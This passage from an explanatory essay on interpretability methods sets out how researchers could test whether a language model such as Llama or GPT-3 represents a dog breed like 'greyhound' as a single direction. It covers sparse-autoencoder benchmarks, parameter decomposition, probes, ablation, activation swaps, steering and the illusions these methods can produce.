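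As a control, Makelov and colleagues also tested an SAE with its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and it did significantly worse. Korznikov and colleagues' editing score likewise dropped for fully fixed decoders. Allowing only two latents probably makes such a test stricter, because random directions can approximate almost any change only when many are combined.

The same method could produce a greyhound vector from prompts that vary the breed, the owner's name and the place. But Makelov and colleagues had to choose the variables themselves, and they could do so only because others had already worked out the circuit. Nobody has worked out a circuit for breeds. Successful edits, like successful steering, also wouldn't rule out that the greyhound vector is a sum of attributes.

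### How reliable the scores are

Researchers usually compare SAEs with a set of tests called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its measures and ran each five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Some measures varied much more between runs than others. One version of the targeted probe perturbation test averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to show a reliable difference. The steadiest classification test averaged 0.763 and required a difference of only 0.004.

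A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, many of them arranged as parents and children. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and added a perfect SAE, whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common directions. A test called spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Scores on a second test, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE matched the true directions. At some settings, scores on both tests got worse as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these two tests.

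The classification tests did better. Their scores were mostly higher when the SAE's directions were closer to the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could cover. But almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on the easiest version, while the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore detect greyhounds almost perfectly even if its greyhound direction is poor, as was the case for the SAEs with random decoders.

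Chanin's preferred test uses 113 classification datasets instead of five, but it still distinguished poorly between SAEs of the same design with slightly different settings. The artificial data can't show that a test is correct for a real language model, because nobody can list a real model's features. All these scores are averages over many latents or concepts, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE's single latent for a breed is right.

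### Adding information about the computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using more information about the model in the search. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Its latents therefore have to help describe what the layer computes. In the squaring network, a transcoder would have to predict the total, so variation that doesn't affect the total would no longer matter.

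A crosscoder describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of latents, so it also shows which patterns persist or change from layer to layer. But a pattern can persist without the model using it. A commenter pointed out that if a layer merely rotates the activations, a curve the model doesn't use will still be there afterwards, and both a transcoder and a crosscoder will divide it into latents. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and also agreed that basic versions of both can still learn a latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for colour and shape.

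End-to-end SAEs also use information from the model's output. Researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and train the SAE to keep the model's later behaviour the same. If no later layer uses the greyhound cluster, leaving it out doesn't change that behaviour, so this training doesn't push the SAE to represent the cluster with a latent. But the SAE is still trained to keep few latents active, which can favour one latent for a breed over several for its attributes. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that any of these methods solves every problem in its current form.

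Their last suggestion was to divide up the weights. Bushnaq has since pursued this at the company Goodfire. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies a vector u by v · x, the dot product of the activation x with another vector v, and outputs the result. One piece might read the breed and write something that makes "track" more likely. If x is perpendicular to v, the output is zero. No piece can correspond to a pattern that the weights don't read, because the pieces must add up to the model's weights. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

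Training searches for pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and the model should need only a few of them for any one text. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces should leave the output the same.

The last condition rules out some misleading divisions. Suppose a matrix D handles all dogs in the same way. We could split it into D for greyhounds, D for whippets and −D as a remainder, which add up to D. On a greyhound text, removing the whippet piece and the remainder together still leaves D, but removing only the remainder leaves 2D. The split therefore fails the test, and a single piece continues to handle all dogs. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the new method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand them. An earlier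 version removed pieces at random.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD used fewer active pieces than transcoders trained on the same model to reach a given accuracy. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' and showed less splitting. VPD also worked on attention, where one computation often involves several heads. Two pieces there jointly detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "his" or "her" and how it closes brackets. As a proof of concept, they also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

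This is the most direct attempt so far to find the units a model uses, rather than just patterns in its activations. But the method's developers produced the evidence themselves, using a model about 2,600 times smaller than GPT-3, and most of it concerns grammar and punctuation. A narrow concept such as a dog breed would be a harder test, which only OpenAI could run on GPT-3.

Weights also don't come with labels. One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq pointed out that we could know all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know what A and B are. Before labeling a part of GPT-3 "greyhound", a researcher would still have to look at the texts for which the model's output depends on that part.

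## Testing a candidate greyhound direction

To test a candidate direction, researchers have to read and change a model's activations, so they need a model with public weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They should first check that it can answer questions about greyhounds, because otherwise a failed test might only mean that the model knows little about the breed. They also need pairs of sentences that differ only in the breed, such as "My neighbour's greyhound slept all day" and the same sentence with "poodle". If they test all 32 of the model's layers, the best result will look good partly by luck, so they should use half of the sentences to choose a layer and report results for the other half.

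### Candidate directions

The simplest candidate is a difference of means: the average activation at "greyhound" minus the average for a comparison group. The result depends on the group. In the earlier four-dimensional example, greyhound minus poodle is (0, 0, 1.5, −0.87), which partly represents "not a poodle". Subtracting the average of many breeds would leave roughly the step from "dog" to "greyhound", and subtracting the average of texts about furniture would leave most of the greyhound vector.

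Researchers could also use the weights of a linear probe as the candidate, or the decoder direction of a latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But the SAE may have no greyhound latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which animals, cities, foods and chemical elements had their own latents. A concept had about an even chance of having one if its name appeared once in every N words of the training text, where N is the number of latents that are ever active. If "greyhound" is one word in two million, an SAE would need about two million active latents to have an even chance of including a greyhound latent. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100,000 latents, so they are more likely to have one for dog breeds in general.

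The activation for the breed's name may also give a candidate direction. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) claim a "self-reference property": the activation for a word such as "France" points in the direction that the model uses for France in every context. They note that attention and the model's last step pass information on through linear maps. If such a map detects France by taking a dot product with a vector w, the activations for all texts about France must give the same dot product. They conclude that the information lies in a fixed subspace, and that if this subspace has one dimension, the word's own activation lies along it.

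Activations can have the same reading along a candidate direction w and still point in different directions. With w = (1, 0), the activations (3, 0) and (3, 5) both give a reading of 3, although they are 59 degrees apart. The activation for "greyhound" presumably also contains information about the word's spelling and its role in the sentence. Saurez and colleagues subtract the average over all the class names, which removes what the names have in common. They say they don't know when the subspace has only one dimension.

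The next step is to compare the candidates' cosines. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, did this for positive and negative sentiment, in what is probably the fullest study of a single direction. They used short film reviews built from a template and found the direction in three ways:

- k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters without labels, with the direction running from one centre to the other
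- a linear probe
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that changing activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible

In Pythia-2.8b, all three directions had very high cosines with one another.

Differences of means from separate sets of greyhound texts, such as texts about racing and texts about pets, would support a single direction if they nearly coincided and were much closer to each other than to the whippet's direction. Wide differences among them would count against it. A low cosine between a probe and a difference of means is less informative, because the best vector for reading a concept from the activations can differ from the best one for writing it into them. High cosines also don't establish whether the breed has a label of its own, since all of these methods could find the same sum of attributes.

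### Reading the breed from new text

A candidate should give higher scores to greyhounds than to whippets, poodles and other dogs. The test texts should also include the Greyhound bus company. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used similar hard cases, in which a related word has a different meaning, to compare ways of detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Chance is 0.5. The same benchmark also tested steering, which it scored from 0 to 2:

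| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A classifier that only counted words detected concepts almost as well as the best directions. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, and its choice of words may have revealed the concept. A "greyhound" direction that scores 0.94 could therefore be detecting little more than words like "racing" and "kennel".

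The SAE latents did poorly, even though Wu and colleagues took their list of concepts from those latents' labels. They attribute this partly to the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. Using labelled examples to choose latents raised the detection score to 0.917, so a researcher should use greyhound texts to find a greyhound latent and not rely on the latents' labels.

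Rare concepts are harder to detect. When only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, the F1 score for the difference of means fell from 0.92 to 0.71 at layer 10 of the smaller model, and the score for SAE latents fell from 0.77 to 0.28. Greyhounds are much rarer than that in ordinary text, so a candidate direction that separates 50 greyhound texts from 50 others may still produce mostly false positives on web pages.

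#### Control tasks

A probe may succeed by detecting the name's tokens. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes as testing whether a method's score drops when the labels are arbitrary. For the greyhound, we could invent ten breed names, put them in the same sentences, and train a probe to detect one of them. Because the breeds are invented, this probe can use only the name. If it scores 0.97 and the greyhound probe scores 0.99, almost all of the greyhound probe's success could come from the name.

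Control tasks can change the ranking of methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-examined the CausalGym benchmark, on which DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying a whole activation from one text to another. After they subtracted the scores on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS still scored higher on the median task in only two of nine model sizes.

#### Descriptions and other languages

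A stronger test is to describe the breed without naming it. Saurez and colleagues wrote 50 such descriptions for each of six animal classes, including mammals, fish, reptiles and birds. They used the activations for the class names as directions, with no training. The right class scored highest for 84% of descriptions in LLaMA3-8B, 76% in Mistral, 72% in Llama 3.2 3B and 25% in GPT-2 small, compared with 17% by chance. These figures are for the best attention head in each model, which makes the method look better than it would with a head chosen in advance. Telling a mammal from a fish is also much easier than telling a greyhound from a whippet.

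Testing the direction on text in other languages also removes the name. Tigges and colleagues used k-means to find a sentiment direction from 60 English adjectives, and it also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. It was also the most active latent, on average, for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of the other languages they tried. The latent was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, much as a greyhound latent might be weakly active on whippets. Breed names need some care in translation, since the German "Windhund" can mean any sighthound, including a whippet.

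Varied texts also help to expose accidental clues. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts about biological weapons. In their training data, instructions about academic formatting happened to accompany harmless prompts. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, the classifiers labelled almost all 900 harmless. On translated and re-encoded text, a classifier using SAE latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations, though the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

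If one threshold on the score separates greyhounds from whippets in texts that name the breed, texts that describe it and translated texts, the breed can be read along that direction. If the score is high only when the name appears, the candidate probably detects the word. If whippets score as high as greyhounds, the candidate probably represents slender racing dogs.

### Removing the direction

If the model needs the direction, removing it should damage the model's knowledge of greyhounds. To remove a direction v from an activation h, we replace h with

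h − (v · h − m)v,

where m is the average of v · h over ordinary text. This gives every activation the same reading along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. We then ask the model about the greyhound's origin, racing and coat, and ask the same questions about poodles and whippets.

We can use the questions about other breeds to check whether the candidate includes the parent concept, "dog". Suppose a poodle's activation is d + p and the candidate is (d + g)/√2, the combined latent that absorption produces, where d stands for "dog", p for "poodle" and g for "greyhound". Setting the activation's component along the candidate to zero leaves 0.5d + p − 0.5g. This removes half of the "dog" component, so the model may also get facts about poodles wrong.

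Tigges and colleagues removed the DAS direction for sentiment from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b. They used only short reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The removal reduced it to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar test on longer reviews, accuracy fell to 57%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Removing a random direction is a weak control because activations usually vary little along it, so removing it barely changes them. For the greyhound, it would be better to remove the whippet's direction and a direction for racing, and check that the model can still recall facts about greyhounds.

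The sentiment experiments also show why researchers should remove a direction at other words and punctuation, not only at the concept's own word. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell to 82%, because the model had collected information about the preceding phrase there. Similarly, in "The greyhound, which had just woken up, ran", a later layer might get the breed from a comma instead of from the word itself.

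#### What else carries the breed

After removing the direction, researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe can still identify greyhounds in new texts, another direction carries information about the breed. Researchers can remove that direction too and check whether the model now fails to recall the greyhound facts that survived the first removal. If it does, the model was using both directions. If it still recalls them, later layers may not use the extra information.

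The model's accuracy on sentiment in short reviews was still 12 points above chance, which suggests that it had other information to use. At the commas, however, the sentiment direction seems to have carried almost all the useful information. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, and removing only the direction lowered it by 18.

Deleting a latent's contribution removes a direction less thoroughly. Bricken and colleagues found that they could classify prompts about as well from an SAE's reconstruction error alone as from its latents or the full activations. They didn't investigate why, but suggested that the sparsity penalty makes latents' values too small. If an activation contains 1 unit of "greyhound" and the latent's value is 0.8, subtracting its contribution leaves 0.2 units. A probe can easily detect those 0.2 units if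 the rest of the activation varies little in the same direction.

If greyhound is a single direction, a model with that direction removed should get greyhound facts wrong but still get facts about other breeds right. A new probe trained to detect greyhounds after the removal should do no better than chance. If the model still gets greyhound facts right, either it doesn't rely on the direction or it can get the breed from elsewhere.

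### Swapping one breed for another

Removal shows whether a direction is necessary, but it doesn't show that the direction is enough to set the breed. For that, we can run the model on a greyhound sentence and replace the reading along v with the reading from the matching poodle sentence. If h and s are the activations for the greyhound and poodle sentences, the new activation is

h + (v · s − v · h)v.

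In the four-dimensional example, the greyhound is (3, 2, 1, 0), the poodle is (3, 2, −0.5, 0.87), and the step from "dog" to "greyhound" is (0, 0, 1, 0). Replacing the greyhound's component along this step with the poodle's gives (3, 2, −0.5, 0), which is no longer a greyhound but lacks the poodle's fourth component. To get the poodle, we have to swap that component too.

We could instead swap along the difference between the two vectors, which turns the greyhound vector into exactly the poodle vector. But this works for any two vectors, so success with one pair is little evidence of how the model represents breeds. We would learn much more if the same greyhound component also worked in sentences about pugs, beagles and other dogs after we removed their own breed components.

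We then ask about largely unrelated traits that depend on the breed, such as its origin, whether it races and what its coat is like. If the answers all change together, while the language and the fact that the animal is a dog stay the same, that is evidence for a single variable. If the coat changes but the origin doesn't, the candidate probably represents an attribute. A failed swap isn't conclusive, because a better estimate of the direction might work, as it did for the parent concepts that Sakata and colleagues edited.

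Tigges and colleagues made this kind of swap in Pythia-1.4b. A score of 100% means that the model's preference for positive over negative words reversed and kept its full strength.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The direction that DAS found from a few template sentences reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases on real reviews. Using two or three dimensions instead of one hardly changed the score on template reviews (110.4% and 110.2%) and lowered it on real reviews. This suggests that one dimension captured most of what DAS could find. If a breed took up several dimensions, as the weekday circles do, we would expect the score to improve clearly as we swapped more of them at once. But sentiment is an easier case than a breed because it has two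 opposite ends and no sibling concepts.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations without using a second text. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the steering score combines how well the response incorporates the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. A linear probe detected concepts about as well as a difference of means but scored less than half as high on steering, which fits the earlier point that reading and writing a concept can need different vectors. SAE latents steered worse than a difference of means, and asking for the concept in a prompt worked far better than either. These scores measure how well a method controls a model, so a poor score doesn't show that the model lacks a variable for the concept.

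### How a successful intervention can mislead

A model may write about greyhounds after a change that has little to do with how it normally represents them.

#### Oversized pushes

Suppose the model represents "greyhound" along a direction g, with values normally between 0 and 1, and a candidate direction has a cosine of 0.2 with g. Adding 10 units of the candidate adds 2 units along g, twice the normal maximum. The model might well start to write about greyhounds, even though the candidate is 78 degrees away from g.

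The best-known demonstration of steering used a push of this size. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They considered such results compelling evidence that their labels matched how the model uses its latents. The direction clearly affects what the model writes about the bridge, but at that strength a much less accurate direction might have done the same. I find it more convincing that the latent responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method they tested, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. A swap partly avoids this problem because it uses a reading from a real text.

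#### Dormant pathways

Even a swap can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. If x is 1 for a greyhound and 0 for a poodle, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third,

which equals x. The network uses only the third unit. It ignores the first, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

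The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) doesn't involve the third unit. The greyhound activation (1, 0, 1) has a reading of 0.71 along v, and the poodle activation (0, 0, 0) has a reading of 0. Replacing the greyhound's reading with the poodle's gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output is −1 + 1 = 0, as for a real poodle. The first unit provides the difference between the breeds and the second provides the effect on the output, so swapping either unit alone would leave the output unchanged.

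Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They searched the 3,072 neurons of layer 8 for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Swapping all 3,072 values strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8%, but swapping along a single direction found by DAS weakened it by 46.7%. After they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the swap weakened the preference by only 13.5%.

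They got a different result in the residual stream after the same layer. A DAS direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually favoured the wrong name, and after a similar removal the reduction was still 127.5%. They argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, which is one reason to look for a greyhound direction there.

Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the three-unit network, which pathway is in use and which is dormant depends on the choice of coordinates, because a rotation can swap the two. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream.

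#### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing each swap along a direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest has the opposite effect.

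DAS tends to find such parts because its training usually rewards larger effects. In a small Qwen model, a DAS direction for sentiment just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. In six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where swapping the whole activation had no clear effect, and DAS found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them. So finding a DAS direction for "greyhound" at some layer would be weak evidence that the model uses the breed there.

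They also re-ran the sentiment experiment that had scored 109.8%. Swapping the whole layer scores exactly 100% in that set-up, so a higher score cannot mean that the direction captures sentiment better than the full activation does. Their result was 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so it is unclear whether the true score exceeds 100%.

For a greyhound direction, we should report the effect of swapping the whole activation, the effect of swapping only the direction, and the ratio of the two. If swapping the whole activation does nothing, a strong effect from the direction isn't evidence that the model uses the activation at that place. We should also swap the direction while holding attention fixed, since a direction can work by making later tokens attend more to the altered one. At a verb in one film review, the DAS direction had 8.5 times the effect of the whole activation,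 and holding attention fixed removed 89% of the direction's effect. A difference of means is safer for this test because no training pushes it towards a large effect. Across most of the tasks, its total effect was 0.88 times that of the whole activation.

### Reversing the attributes

A direction that passes all these tests could still be a sum of attributes, so we repeat them with a small, slow, long-haired greyhound and with a dog of another breed that is large, fast and short-haired. Together with ordinary dogs of both breeds, this gives four kinds of text. For the other breed we could use a Pekingese, which is normally small, slow and long-haired. The readings along an ideal candidate would be:

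| Text | Breed label only | Attributes only | Equal parts of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyhound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greyhound with reversed attributes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pekingese with reversed attributes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary Pekingese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate how much the breed itself contributes, we subtract the average for the two Pekingese from the average for the two greyhounds. The difference is 1 if the direction represents only the breed label, 0 if it represents only the attributes, and 0.5 if it represents both equally. We should also repeat the swap on the unusual greyhound and check whether the answer about its origin still changes, since the reversed attributes don't affect that answer.

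The choice of layer matters. Tigges and colleagues examined negated phrases such as "Don't doubt it" in GPT-2 small. In early layers, the activation at "doubt" was negative along the sentiment direction, as it is for the word on its own, but it became positive several layers later. The sign changed in 96% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on how they found the direction. Since "greyhound" may likewise still activate "fast" in a text about a slow dog, we should first check that a probe for speed reads "slow" at the layer we are testing.

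### What later weights read

To check whether a model uses a direction, we can work backwards from the parts of the model that depend on the concept, as Makelov and colleagues did for the order of the names. Earlier research had identified three attention heads that copy a name to the output. Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient of these heads' attention, the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts attention from one name to the other. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5%, close to the 123.6% from swapping the whole activation, even though they hadn't trained the direction to change the output.

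Nobody has identified the corresponding heads for dog breeds, but we can use the model's answers instead. For each of several facts, we compute the gradient of the log odds between two answers, such as "short" and "curly" for the coat. If the model has a separate breed variable, the gradients for origin, racing and coat should all have a substantial component along the candidate direction. If it uses attributes instead, the racing gradient should point mostly along the "fast" direction and the coat gradient mostly along the "short-haired" direction.

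A gradient alone isn't enough, because it can also point along a dormant direction. In the three-unit network, the second unit has the largest weight but never varies. So we also have to check that ordinary greyhound and poodle texts differ along the shared component, and that swapping it changes the answers.

Templeton and colleagues ran a similar check on a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. When the model had to work out the result of code that used addition, this latent was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer. When they activated it on code that did something else, the model answered as if the code added numbers.

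### Which results favour which hypothesis

The table leaves out cosines and detection scores because good results on them would fit almost every hypothesis. The first two rows are compatible with each other, because the step from "dog" to "greyhound" can be the breed's direction. They differ in whether the vector that represents the breed also contains "dog". Real results may fall between rows, for example if a model uses both a breed label and the breed's attributes.

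| Removing the candidate | Swapping breeds | Reversing the attributes | What later weights read | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only greyhound facts fail, and no new probe finds the breed | One component changes origin, racing and coat together | The reading hardly changes | The same direction for every greyhound fact | Own direction |
| Removing the whole vector damages facts about all dogs, while removing the last step damages only greyhound facts | The last step works on other dogs but not on cats | The reading along the last step hardly changes | "Dog" for general facts and the last step for facts about the breed | Parent plus step |
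| Facts about other thin, fast dogs fail too | Each attribute changes its own consequences | The reading falls to that of an ordinary Pekingese | Different attributes for different facts | Sum of attributes |
| Many greyhound facts survive until several directions are gone | The swap works well only with several dimensions at once | The reading hardly changes in the full set of dimensions | Several directions in combination | Several dimensions |
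| No small set of directions accounts for the greyhound facts | Each fact needs a different direction | Results differ from fact to fact | No component shared between facts | No unified feature |
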